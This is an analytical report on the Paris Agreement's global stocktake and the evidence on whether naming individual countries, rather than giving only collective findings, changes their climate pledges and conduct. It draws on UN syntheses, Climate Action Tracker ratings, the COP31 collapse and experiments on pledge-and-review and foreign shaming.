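Most parties said that the stocktake had informed their new pledges. IISD's *Ahead of COP 30, UNFCCC Publishes Synthesis of 64 NDCs* reports that 88 per cent of countries in the first synthesis, which covered 64 pledges, said so, and 80 per cent explained how. By 31 August 2026 there were 127 new pledges representing 154 parties. WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), a news agency report, gives the share by then as 90 per cent, which is about 139 parties.

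Since the rules require governments to answer the question, a high rate of positive answers is weak evidence of influence. *GST in NDCs* (Beuermann, Brandemann and colleagues, 2026), a study for the German Environment Agency, looked for more specific evidence by searching 75 pledges submitted by the end of January 2026 for links to 14 paragraphs on emissions in the Dubai decision. A language model did the search, and the researchers checked its results by hand. They counted the pledges that credited the stocktake separately from those that dealt with the topic at all.

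| What the Dubai decision covered | Pledges that credit the stocktake (of 75) | Pledges that cover the topic (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting nature and ecosystems | 31 | 72 |
| Targets for the whole economy | 31 | 66 |
| Circular economy (reuse and recycling) | 16 | 61 |
| Revisiting and strengthening 2030 targets | 7 | 13 |

Most governments that covered ecosystems or economy-wide targets did not mention the stocktake when they did so. They may have had those policies already, or they may have followed the stocktake without crediting it. A government that does credit the stocktake may also be describing a plan it made for other reasons.

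The last row is the best evidence on collective requests. The Dubai request that parties strengthen their 2030 targets did not name any of them, and only seven of the 75 pledges referred to it. Some governments could fairly believe that they had already complied, and the new pledges were mainly about 2035, so leaving out the request did not always mean refusing it. Still, governments can easily ignore a request when each one decides whether it applies to them.

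Governments credited the paragraph on tripling renewable energy capacity and doubling the rate of improvement in energy efficiency in 45 pledges, more than any other paragraph. They credited the one on phasing out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies in only 14. Beuermann and colleagues conclude that governments take up benchmarks with numbers more readily. But renewable power was also the cheap and popular option, so tripling it was an easier request than cutting subsidies, with or without a number. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (December 2026), Stiell, the UN's climate chief, reported that renewables made up over 85 per cent of the power capacity added worldwide in the previous year.

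Beuermann and her colleagues also name countries, which the UN's summaries of the same pledges generally avoid. They report that China, Brazil and Indonesia left out the subsection in which parties explain how the stocktake informed their pledges. In June 2026, UNFCCC reported that 83 per cent of parties had given this explanation. That figure counts each party equally, so readers can't tell from it whether these three countries, which together emit about a third of the world's greenhouse gases, gave one.

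### What the pledges add up to

*World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports, from the UN's October synthesis, that global emissions in 2035 will be 6 per cent below their 2019 level if every party carries out its new pledge, or 9 per cent below with the conditional parts. Limiting warming to about 1.5 °C would take a cut of around 60 per cent, and staying below 2 °C would take 37 per cent. *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (Business Standard, 2026) reports a best estimate of 1.7 to 2.3 °C of warming this century if governments also meet their long-term targets.

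The estimated cut for 2035 had been larger a year earlier. The UN first put it at 10 per cent, and Stiell's *Message to Parties and observers* raised it to 12 in November 2025. It later fell, partly because the UN removed the American pledge when the United States left, and partly because actual pledges replaced the UN's estimates for countries that had not yet submitted one.

UNEP's Emissions Gap Report, published on 21 October 2026, uses a later starting point. It estimates that the pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while keeping the overshoot of 1.5 °C as small as possible would require a 45 per cent cut, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Warming would reach 2.6 °C by 2100 if governments delivered their pledges and made similar efforts afterwards, and 2.8 °C under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed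 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

A collective figure can hide the reason for a change. The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver appeared to shrink in 2026. According to the Mail & Guardian, UNEP explained that analysts had replaced the American pledge with projections based on American policies. The United States had been far off its pledge, so its departure narrowed the gap. Without that change, there was little overall progress. UNEP's readers know this because UNEP names the United States, whereas a stocktake that reported only the total would record an improvement that had mostly not happened.

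UNEP also changed the scenario it uses to measure the emissions gap. Its 2026 report puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes. Against the previous year's 1.5 °C scenario, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's copy of UNEP's summary. UNEP made the change because the old scenario, with little or no overshoot, was no longer achievable. The change was reasonable and UNEP explained it, but anyone comparing headline numbers could mistake the loss of the old goal for progress.

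### Why the effect cannot be read off

In Belém, the parties credited themselves with "significant collective progress", citing a fall in expected warming from more than 4 °C before the Paris Agreement to between 2.3 and 2.5 °C, according to UNFCCC. Stiell similarly compared the 12 per cent cut with the increase of 20 to 48 per cent projected for 2035 before the treaty. According to a footnote to his message, this range comes from scenarios with no climate policy or very moderate policy. By making this comparison, he credits the treaty with everything that has gone better than in those scenarios, including the fall in the price of solar panels.

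The stocktake's own share must be smaller. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 0.3 °C less warming under countries' pledges than the previous year's report had. Changes in method accounted for 0.1 °C of that drop, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1 °C. That leaves about 0.1 °C for the new pledges, and governments might have made some or all of those anyway. In 2026 the projection was back at 2.6 °C, which Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report, attributed to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

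Climate Action Tracker, an independent research group that also rates individual governments, projects 2.6 °C of warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) concludes that the 2035 round of targets did not meaningfully improve the outlook.

The data are not enough to attribute this weak response to the missing names. All parties received the same collective finding on the same day, so there is no group of similar countries that received a named finding or none. The treaty already required new pledges in 2025, and wars, energy prices and elections also affected them. Naming countries might have produced more pressure, or it may be that no finding of any kind would have moved these governments. The experiments on shaming discussed later are better suited to distinguishing these explanations.

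### Failure in Antalya

Another supposed benefit of leaving names out is that governments can agree on the text, and the climate conference of November 2026 (COP31) tested this. Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports that the parties in Antalya failed to adopt a cover decision for the first time since Copenhagen in 2009. A cover decision is the general political statement that each conference usually adopts.

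Like earlier texts, the draft did not name individual countries. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), in a version dated 16 November, commended the 163 parties that had submitted new pledges and the 80 that had long-term strategies, and urged the rest to follow. There had also been 80 long-term strategies a year earlier in Belém. The draft also recognised a "positive uptake" of the first stocktake.

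The parties were divided over fossil fuels. In the first stocktake they had agreed to transition away from them, and more than 130 countries wanted the new text to repeat this. Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted stronger language. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels, and the European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama and several island states rejected it. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, blames the EU and reports that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weaknesses on finance. Whoever was responsible, the parties could not reaffirm the best-known sentence of their collective finding three years after adopting it.

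One complaint was about the lack of names. The draft acknowledged that past emissions had used up at least four-fifths of the carbon budget for 1.5 °C, the total the world could emit while staying within that limit, but it did not say whose emissions they were. India, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, asked, "Whose emissions?" In the earlier talks over equity, developing countries had likewise sought criticism of developed countries as a group.

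The collapse did not cancel the stocktake or the conference's other work. Parties adopted separate decisions on adaptation, climate finance and other matters, but not on extending the work programme for cutting emissions, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*. They also failed to agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, as Chatterjee and Kung report. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries signed up to a target to meet 35 per cent of final energy use with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Barrett's model would predict something like this, with a smaller group going further than the whole membership could agree to.

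### The biodiversity review

Three weeks before the Antalya talks collapsed, the parties to another near-universal treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, met in Yerevan, Armenia, and agreed on the result of their first collective review. They reviewed progress towards the 23 targets for 2030 that they had set in the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework of 2022. According to Down To Earth, the world is on course to meet only one of them, Target 8, which concerns the effects of climate change on biodiversity. In the outcome, the parties noted "with deep concern" that they would miss the framework's goals unless they rapidly accelerated action.

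Countries choose their own national targets, as they do under the Paris Agreement, and almost 90 per cent of parties have set some. Governments assessed their own progress, and fewer than half of the targets they assessed are on track.

The framework's review mechanisms are to be facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive, and to respect national sovereignty, wording familiar from the climate talks. The framework calls for a global review of "collective progress" but does not itself contain a rule as explicit as the Katowice ban on focusing on individual countries. The parties also provided for a separate country-by-country review for states that volunteer.

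The meeting ended with the Yerevan Pathway, a set of priorities up to 2030 covering harmful subsidies, finance for developing countries and stronger monitoring. allAfrica reports that the parties adopted nearly 50 decisions. Governments agreed on a bleak collective finding in October but failed to agree on a text that named no one in November, which suggests that the subject of a text matters more to consensus than whether it names anyone.

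The poor results are weak evidence about the review's format, because the targets were off course before it took place. The convention's previous set, the 20 Aichi targets for 2020, did no better without a global review of this kind. The world fully met none of them.

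## How are individual countries judged elsewhere, and what can go wrong?

Three official procedures examine the parties to the Paris Agreement one at a time, separately from the stocktake. Experts check each country's report, other governments question it, and a committee writes to countries that have missed a deadline. All three can produce findings about individual countries, but none may judge whether a pledge is large enough. Researchers outside the UN do judge this, using standards that governments have never agreed on.

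### Expert review under Article 13

Under Article 13, experts review national reports that are due every two years, though the least developed countries and small island states may choose whether to file them. Decision 18/CMA.1, which the parties adopted at Katowice, sets the rules for reviewing these biennial transparency reports.

A team of experts reviews each report. Governments nominate most of the experts, who serve as individuals. One lead reviewer comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The team sends its questions at least four weeks before the review and drafts its report within two months after it. The government under review then has a month to comment, or three months if it is a developing country that needs the time. The final version is published on the UNFCCC website. Because the government can comment but has no veto, the team avoids the consensus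 problem that affects conference texts.

The reviewers check whether the country followed the reporting rules and consider how far it has carried out its NDC. They also list improvements to its reporting, called "recommendations" where the country missed something the rules say it "shall" do and "encouragements" where the rule is softer. A country could therefore be far behind its target and receive no recommendation, provided that it documented the shortfall properly.

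Under paragraph 149 of the decision, reviewers "shall not" make political judgements or review the "adequacy or appropriateness" of a party's NDC. They also may not review the adequacy of its domestic actions or of the support it gives to others, or question a developing country's claim that it needs more flexible rules.

Suppose a country has pledged to halve its emissions by 2030 and has cut them by 20 per cent so far. Reviewers may report both figures, but they may not say that the pledge is too small. On a plain reading, they may not say that the country's policies are too weak to meet it either, so the paragraph restricts findings on delivery as well as on adequacy. The parties also used firmer wording here than in the rule for the stocktake's outputs, where they wrote only "should".

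The first round of reviews has been slow. Experts had finished about 50 by January 2026, according to a UN text that EnviroNews Nigeria reposted. They had finished 82 by June and only 84 by 10 July, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026). WAM reported that 137 parties had filed reports by the end of October, covering some 85 per cent of global emissions. The second reports were due on 31 December 2026, before experts had finished reviewing the first.

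Outsiders can use the same reports more freely. Elliott (2026), in *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*, used them to judge whether members of the G20, a group of large economies, were on track to meet their commitments. That judgement relies on data that the governments supplied themselves.

### Questions from other governments

After the expert review, governments question each other in the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Any party may send written questions through an online platform, and the country under review should try to answer them a month before the session. It may also reply that a question is outside the scope. The secretariat publishes the questions and answers. At the session, the country gives a presentation and any other party can ask more questions. The public can watch a recording.

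The first session took place in Bonn on 21 June 2025. Parties had a month that spring to send in questions, according to UNFCCC's *First working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress*. UNFCCC's *New Era of Climate Transparency Begins at June Climate Meetings* (2025) quotes a speaker who called the process "a dialogue, not a review". The process ends in a procedural summary with no verdict.

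The third session, in June 2026, was much larger. Over four days, 37 countries presented their reports, including China, Japan, Brazil, Germany and Indonesia, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). Twenty-five parties asked 148 written questions, an average of four per presenting country. About half concerned emissions policies and how countries were carrying out their NDCs. China appeared in the same session as Bhutan, Georgia, Ghana, Kenya, Maldives, Mauritius and Uzbekistan.

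Four questions is light scrutiny for a country the size of China, and about seven in eight parties asked no questions. The process is also behind schedule. Only 49 parties had been through it by July 2026, and UNFCCC had scheduled 37 more for the Antalya conference in November. That would leave 108 parties still to go, with only one more session, in mid-2027, before the second round begins at the end of that year.

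### The committee that names silent countries

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement set up a committee of twelve experts to help countries carry out the treaty and to promote compliance, without being adversarial or punitive. One of its co-chairs is Christina Voigt, a lawyer who argued in 2014 that the talks needed a common understanding of how to share the effort. The committee cannot provide one, because its rules bar it from considering the content of an NDC.

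The committee may act without a country's consent only on simple factual matters. It can check whether a country has a current pledge in the UN registry, has filed its reports and has taken part in the questioning. It needs the country's consent to take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between the country's reports and the reporting rules. In July 2026 the members were still discussing how to recognise such inconsistencies.

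By then 45 of the 194 parties had not submitted a new NDC, although all 194 had an NDC in force, old or new. Of the 119 parties that must file transparency reports, 14 had not filed everything. The committee had written to the countries concerned, and according to the UNFCCC, 12 of them had answered none of its letters. The committee's members disagreed over whether to name these 12 and postponed the decision in July, as they had at the previous meeting.

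According to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which relays a report by Climate Home News, the committee decided in September to name the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea in a note to its annual report because they lacked national climate plans (NDCs). The committee said it did this to encourage engagement, and it invited the three to a meeting in early 2027 to discuss their difficulties. It also acknowledged that limited national capacity might explain the delays.

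The list had shrunk from twelve countries to three in about three months. Some of the other nine may have replied to avoid being named, but the committee had also sent reminders and invited them to a consultation, so the drop is only suggestive evidence that the prospect of being named had an effect.

This is a narrow reason to name a country. Around 30 countries still had no new NDC, including Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina, but the note did not name those three. A government can evidently stay off the list by answering a letter. The advantage of such a narrow test is that nobody can dispute whether a country replied.

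### How Climate Action Tracker rates a country

Climate Action Tracker, the independent research group whose warming projections appeared earlier, rates individual governments' targets and policies, which UN reviewers are not allowed to do. Its five categories run from "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible" down to "Critically insufficient".

Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* describes how its researchers rate individual countries. They rate a country's current policies by the emissions they expect if the government carries out every policy it already has. They also rate its target for domestic emissions, what it has promised to do with its own resources at home or abroad, and, for richer countries, its climate finance. The researchers leave net-zero targets out of the rating because they think near-term efforts will decide the outcome. They also leave out emissions from land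 use and forests, which swing widely from year to year. Leaving these out helps countries where deforestation is a major source of emissions, although the researchers flag those countries.

The researchers next choose two yardsticks. The first, the "modelled domestic pathway", starts from models that find the cheapest way for the world to limit warming. The researchers scale the regional results down to single countries, using each country's economy and population. The pathway shows where it would be cheapest to cut emissions, whoever pays.

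The second yardstick is the fair share, which depends on an effort-sharing rule. Climate Action Tracker (2021) lists the principles that such rules draw on: responsibility for past emissions, capacity to pay, potential for cutting, equal emissions per person and the need for development. The researchers collect published studies that apply different principles, add their own calculations and derive a range of fair emissions for each country. They then work out which levels within those ranges would lead to 1.5 °C of warming, 2 °C and so on if all countries applied them.

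Each target or policy can then be categorized by how warm the world would get if every country made a similar effort.

| Rating | Warming if all countries did likewise |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | Within the 1.5 °C limit |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2 °C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2 to 3 °C |
| Highly insufficient | 3 to 4 °C |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4 °C |

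In the last step, the researchers average the finance rating with the fair-share target where there is one, average the result with the domestic emissions target, and then average that with the policies. A country that lands between two categories gets the worse one.

Japan's 2021 rating shows how this works. Japan had one 2030 emissions target that did not distinguish between cuts at home and abroad, so the researchers rated the same number twice. It was almost sufficient against the modelled domestic pathway and insufficient against Japan's fair share. Japan's policies were rated insufficient and its finance critically insufficient. If we number the categories from 1 (best) to 5, finance (5) and the fair-share target (3) average 4. Averaging that with the domestic target (2) gives 3, and the policies are also at 3, so the overall rating is insufficient.

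Ethiopia was rated better, at almost sufficient, though its emissions were set to keep rising. It has emitted little in the past and has little money, so its fair share set no limit on its emissions, and both its own target and its policies got the top rating. Only the target that depended on foreign support was rated highly insufficient. That rating counts as 4 and the top rating as 1, so the two targets average 2.5. Averaging that with the 1 for policies gives 1.75, which rounds to the worse category, almost sufficient.

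Ethiopia's overall rating is better than Japan's mostly because Ethiopia has a smaller obligation to cut emissions. Someone who looked only at the overall ratings might think that Ethiopia was closer to eliminating its emissions. The researchers publish the separate parts of each rating to prevent this misreading, but newspapers tend to print only the one-word rating.

The researchers have changed their method. When they began in 2009, they rated targets only against fair shares, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Redefining climate action*. They added the second yardstick because many fair-share studies imply that some countries may go on emitting at high levels, and the remaining carbon budget had become too small for that. In September 2023 they began updating the second yardstick with newer scenarios, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways*. Both changes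 are reasonable, but either could change a country's rating even if its conduct stayed the same.

At the end of 2025, the tracker placed the United States and Russia in the bottom category, China and India in the category above, and the European Union and Japan in the middle category. The Katowice rules don't allow the stocktake or an expert review to contain such a list.

The method has some independent support. Ritz (2022), in the legal article *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States' Mitigation Obligations*, examined the tool behind the tracker's fair shares and found it the best available way of dividing the effort among states. This ranks the tool against other methods but leaves open whether any method is good enough to support an official finding.

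### Dividing the same gap differently

An example shows how much depends on the effort-sharing rule. Countries A, B and C emit 60, 40 and 20 units a year, 120 in all, and have agreed to cut the total to 60. A has 10 per cent of the three countries' population, B has 50 and C has 40. They pledge to cut their emissions to 35, 26 and 14 units, which adds up to 75, or 15 more than the joint target.

One rule has everybody halve their emissions. Another divides the 60 units equally per head, and a third averages the first two as a compromise.

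| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions now | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Pledged emissions | 35 | 26 | 14 | 75 |
| Allowed if all halve | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Pledge above (+) or below (−) | +5 | +6 | +4 | +15 |
| Allowed per head | 6 | 30 | 24 | 60 |
| Pledge above (+) or below (−) | +29 | −4 | −10 | +15 |
| Allowed under the compromise | 18 | 25 | 17 | 60 |
| Pledge above (+) or below (−) | +17 | +1 | −3 | +15 |

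If every country must halve, all three fall short. B exceeds its allowance by the most units, 6, but C exceeds its allowance by the largest percentage, 40 per cent (4 units over an allowance of 10), against 30 per cent for B and about 17 per cent for A. If each country's share is equal per head, only A exceeds its share, by 29 units, and C could have pledged 10 units more and stayed within its own.

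The differences between pledges and allowances add up to 15 under every rule, because the pledges total 75 and the allowances must total the joint target of 60. The choice of rule only changes how the blame is divided, and with these numbers a hostile reviewer could pick a measure that puts any one of the three at the bottom.

Equal percentage cuts are simple and recognise that a country cannot rebuild its power stations quickly, but they favour the countries that polluted most at the start. C, with four times A's population, would be allowed a third of A's emissions. Equal shares per head treat people alike, but A would have to cut its emissions by 90 per cent. Climate Action Tracker met the same difficulty with real countries. It found that some developed countries' fair shares would require them to cut emissions to around zero within a decade if they made all the cuts at home, so it expects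 them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

Averaging the two rules still involves a choice about how to weight them, and a different weighting would give a different answer. If the halving rule counted for three-quarters instead of half, B's allowance would be 22.5 units and its excess would be 3.5 units instead of 1. C would go from 3 units under its allowance to half a unit over.

### Best prepared for a pandemic

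Climate ratings mostly can't be tested, because no event can show that a fair share was wrong. Events did test an index of readiness for epidemics. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They scored 195 countries out of 100, using public information to answer 140 questions on subjects including laboratories, disease surveillance, emergency plans and hospitals. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was 40.2.

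Covid-19 appeared about two months later. On 26 February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference to show that his country was ready. By the end of the year the United States and the United Kingdom had each recorded more than 1,000 covid deaths per million people, about four times the world average. New Zealand, which had ranked 35th, had recorded 25 deaths in total, and Vietnam, which had ranked 50th, had recorded 35. Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared wealthy countries and found that the index did not predict how well they responded.

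Jennifer Nuzzo, Jessica Bell and Elizabeth Cameron, who helped create the index, defended it in *Suboptimal US Response to COVID-19 Despite Robust Capabilities and Resources* (2020). They argued that the United States had the capacities the index had credited it with but failed to use them well. An index can measure capacities such as laboratories, but it can't be used to predict a president's decisions. The index's creators had also warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared, and the detailed scores gave some warning about the United States, which ranked 175th for access to health care.

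Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), a team that included Nuzzo and Bell, later defended the scores on statistical grounds. They pointed out that many poor countries fail to record most of their covid deaths and that older populations lose more people. They used estimates of excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores had gone on to do better on average.

Both defences have some force. The second suggests that the index measures something relevant across the whole range of countries. But scores that are right on average can still be wrong for the top-ranked countries, which get the most attention. Japan and South Korea ranked well below the United States and lost far fewer people per head, even after allowing for age. Those who make the first defence concede most of what the critics wanted, because the makers had offered a ranking of capacity as a measure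 of preparedness, and the public had read it as a forecast of performance.

The average also hid the weakness over health care, because strong laboratories made up for it. In Climate Action Tracker's ratings, Ethiopia's two top marks similarly outweighed a poor one. Averaging suits qualities that can make up for one another, but it works badly when a single weakness can make the whole effort fail. The overall score doesn't show which kind of quality went into it.

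Someone could also alter the numbers, as happened with the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. But any failings in the health index arose without manipulation.

### Delivery scores hold up better

Scores of delivery are less affected by these problems than the other kind of score, since they need no effort-sharing rule. Reviewers of delivery also measure the result itself, whereas the health index measured capacities that might not be used. There is usually little to average, so good marks can't hide a bad one.

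Delivery scores also have problems. The figures mostly come from the government under review, and the score can't be final until the target year. Before then, a reviewer has to project emissions from current policies, which again requires models and judgement. The worst problem, as the example of four states showed, is that a delivery score rewards a country for promising little. Among the three countries here, A could keep its pledge exactly and still emit 29 units more than its equal share per head.

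An adequacy score addresses the more important question, but less reliably. Publishing one number per country hides the choice of rule behind it, even when that number averages the results of many rules. The tracker partly avoids this by printing the separate ratings.

Reviewers could make adequacy findings more robust by naming a country only when its pledge falls short under every rule with serious support. In the example, A exceeds its allowance under all three rules, by at least 5 units, so a reviewer can call its pledge inadequate without choosing among them. B exceeds its allowance under two rules and C under only one, so the reviewer would name neither. Governments would then argue about which rules to include, and A would propose one that its pledge satisfied. But that is a smaller argument than agreeing on a single formula, and A's motive would be obvious. On the tracker's 2021 ratings,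 Japan's pledge would have failed this test because it fell short of the 1.5 °C level on both measures. Ethiopia's would have passed because the target it set for itself without aid was within its fair share.

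## Does naming a country change what it does?

A finding about a country can change its conduct only if voters, other governments, investors or bankers notice it and care enough to act. The government then has to decide that changing its conduct is easier than arguing back, promising less next time or leaving the agreement. Researchers can't run the Paris Agreement both with and without naming countries, so they have studied these steps separately. Experiments can compare similar groups, but their subjects are students and survey respondents. Studies of historical records do cover governments, but countries that attract criticism differ in many other ways from countries that don't.

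### Grades in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested pledge and review as a game in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. They put 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of five. Each player had five chips worth 10 cents each and 15 worth a euro each, and could keep them or give them to the group. Each chip given paid 5 cents to every player in the group. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, each player lost 20 euros. Every chip beyond the fiftieth cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, so a group that gave all 100 was safe. The loss stood for catastrophic climate change, though the instructions never mentioned the climate.

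Beyond 50 chips, a player who gave an expensive chip paid 1 euro and got back about 45 cents, 5 cents directly and 40 cents from the smaller chance of losing 20 euros. The five players together got back 2.25 euros, so the group gained even though the giver lost money. If everyone gave everything, each player would finish with 24 euros, compared with 14.50 euros if everyone kept everything.

The players first proposed a group target, then announced individual pledges, then gave their chips in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In some groups, the players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw each player's average grade. Depending on the version, they gave the grades after the pledges, between the two rounds of giving, or after the last round. The grades had no effect on anyone's money.

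In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players who knew that grades were coming set higher targets. In two of the three versions, their proposals were about 13 chips above the roughly 79 proposed without grading. Pledges rose with the targets, but contributions rose much less. The groups that graded one another at the end gave 19 per cent more than the ungraded groups, so their average risk of the 20-euro loss was 62 per cent rather than 84. With only about ten groups per version, that difference in contributions could be chance (p = 0.112). Contributions in the other two versions did not differ significantly from those of the ungraded groups either.

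Before anyone had given a chip, players who pledged more got better grades. At the end, among players who had given the same amount, those who had promised more got worse grades. In the earlier example of four states, B promised to cut 50 units and cut 30. These players would have graded B below a state that promised 30 and cut 30. They also graded themselves more kindly, giving themselves an average of 2.4 in the final version, while their fellow players gave them 3.6.

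Free riders were the main cause of low giving. The six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer averaged 1.66 players who gave almost nothing in the first round, compared with 0.09 in the eleven most generous groups. The other players cut their own giving when they saw this. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that negotiators should combine review with other measures because relying on it alone to change free riders would be imprudent.

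*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports a larger online test with 371 people from a Singapore university's subject pool. Players in groups of three chose how much to produce in each of 18 rounds. Producing more earned a player more, but it raised everyone's risk of losing their earnings for the round to a disaster. In some versions the players pledged to limit their production, and in some they also rated each other by moving up to three reputation points each round from one fellow player to the other. The experimenters had a tree planted in the name of each group's best-rated player.

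Average production was 23.5 units without pledges or ratings, 23.2 with ratings, 23.6 with pledges and 23.5 with both. The best level for the group was 19.2. Players gave heavy producers poor ratings, but they tended to drop back towards the average in the next round anyway. Once Del Ponte and colleagues allowed for this, the poor ratings had no effect on how much heavy producers made.

Ratings may even have weakened the pledges. Without ratings, 33 per cent of pledges were to produce less than the player had before pledging began, compared with 16 per cent with ratings. This difference isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A plausible explanation is that players gave no credit for ambitious pledges, and in the version without fines they even rewarded unambitious ones, so a player who cared about reputation had no reason to promise much.

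Del Ponte and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments in which players could express disapproval without imposing a fine. Disapproval increased cooperation slightly or not at all, and the effect tended to fade. Pledging has worked better in some laboratory experiments. In one test of a pledge-and-review bargaining procedure, players cooperated more because they could find out, without risk, how cooperative their partners were.

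In both games, every player could see what each of the others had pledged and done, even in the versions without grades or ratings. The experimenters therefore tested whether grades or ratings have any effect beyond that of showing each player's record. They didn't compare showing each player's record with showing only the group's total, which is the choice that the drafters of a stocktake face. In older public-goods experiments that did make this comparison, Jane Sell and Rick Wilson (1991) found that players gave more when they could see each person's contribution than when they saw only the total, but Joachim Weimann (1994) found no such difference.

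### What voters make of foreign criticism

Unlike students in a game, governments have voters. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz used four survey experiments in the United States to test whether foreign criticism changes what voters think of their government. In the first, with 2,884 adults in autumn 2018, respondents read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent. The researchers randomly varied what the government then did and whether "many countries" said the United States should be ashamed of itself. They then asked whether respondents approved of the government's conduct.

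| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Criticism mattered only when the government had done part of what it promised. Hardly anyone approved of doing nothing, so criticism could hardly lower approval further. Respondents were more ambivalent about the 5 per cent cut, and foreigners could persuade many of them that it broke a promise. Without criticism, approval was 9 points higher for a government that made the full cut than for one that made the 5 per cent cut. When foreigners criticised only broken pledges, the difference was about 30 points.

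In the last row, the government had kept its pledge to cut emissions by 25 per cent, and foreign critics said only that it was doing too little. Approval barely moved overall, though it fell by 9 points among Democrats and rose by 5 among Republicans. On this evidence, foreign critics can hurt a government that fails to deliver, but they have much less effect when they say a pledge it has kept was too small. Tingley and Tomz kept the size of the pledge the same throughout, so they did not test whether a government could avoid the criticism by pledging only 5 per cent.

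Governments can also limit the damage by responding to their critics. In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the government admitted that its critics were right, apologised and promised to do more. This reduced the loss of approval for the 5 per cent cut from 22 points to 8. In the third, with 1,214 people, the government told other countries not to meddle, which reduced the loss only to 16 points. Defiance helped the government among Republicans and independents but hurt it among Democrats. An apology is easy to make, and Tingley and Tomz did not test how often voters would accept one from a government that kept missing its target.

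The fourth experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, varied who did the criticising. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points, with no systematic difference between criticism from allies and from other countries. In the Universal Periodic Review, by contrast, governments accept criticism more readily from strategic partners.

These are probably upper limits on the effect. Every respondent in the criticism groups read about the criticism, but many real voters would never hear of it. The scenario was also hypothetical, and respondents judged a single policy, while voters deciding whether to keep a government might also weigh other issues.

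### When criticism backfires

Tingley and Tomz reviewed the opposing argument, made by the political scientist Rochelle Terman about human rights. She argues that citizens often see foreign condemnation as a threat to their country's status, and that leaders can gain support by defying it. Some leaders then go further with the criticized policy.

In *Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming* (2022), Matias Spektor, Umberto Mignozzetti and Guilherme Fasolin report a survey experiment in Brazil in which foreign criticism of the country's environmental record provoked a nationalist reaction. President Jair Bolsonaro had reacted similarly in August 2019, when France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called the Amazon fires an international crisis and Bolsonaro accused him of a colonialist mindset. But Macron also threatened to oppose a trade agreement between the European Union and South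 American countries, and within days Bolsonaro sent the army to fight the fires. The trade threat probably mattered more to him than the criticism, but neither had a lasting effect, since deforestation rose in each of the next two years.

Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2019) studied foreign criticism of human rights in China, where officials control much of what citizens hear about it. He found that state media publicised some of this criticism, particularly when it came from the United States and looked like an attack by a rival. In his survey experiments, American criticism could make Chinese respondents more satisfied with their country's human rights record. A government that controls the news can therefore use a finding against it to rally support.

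The American and Brazilian experiments both concerned the climate, but their results differ. Brazilians were reacting to criticism of how their country runs its own territory, while Americans were judging a promise their government had made to others. Leaders may find it easier to present the first kind of criticism as interference. With one experiment in each country, this explanation is only a guess.

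Criticism can also weaken the rule it is meant to defend. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2018), whom Tingley and Tomz cite, argue that publicising violations can make them seem normal. Collective-only findings may have the same drawback, because they tell each government that many others are also falling short.

### What climate negotiators expect

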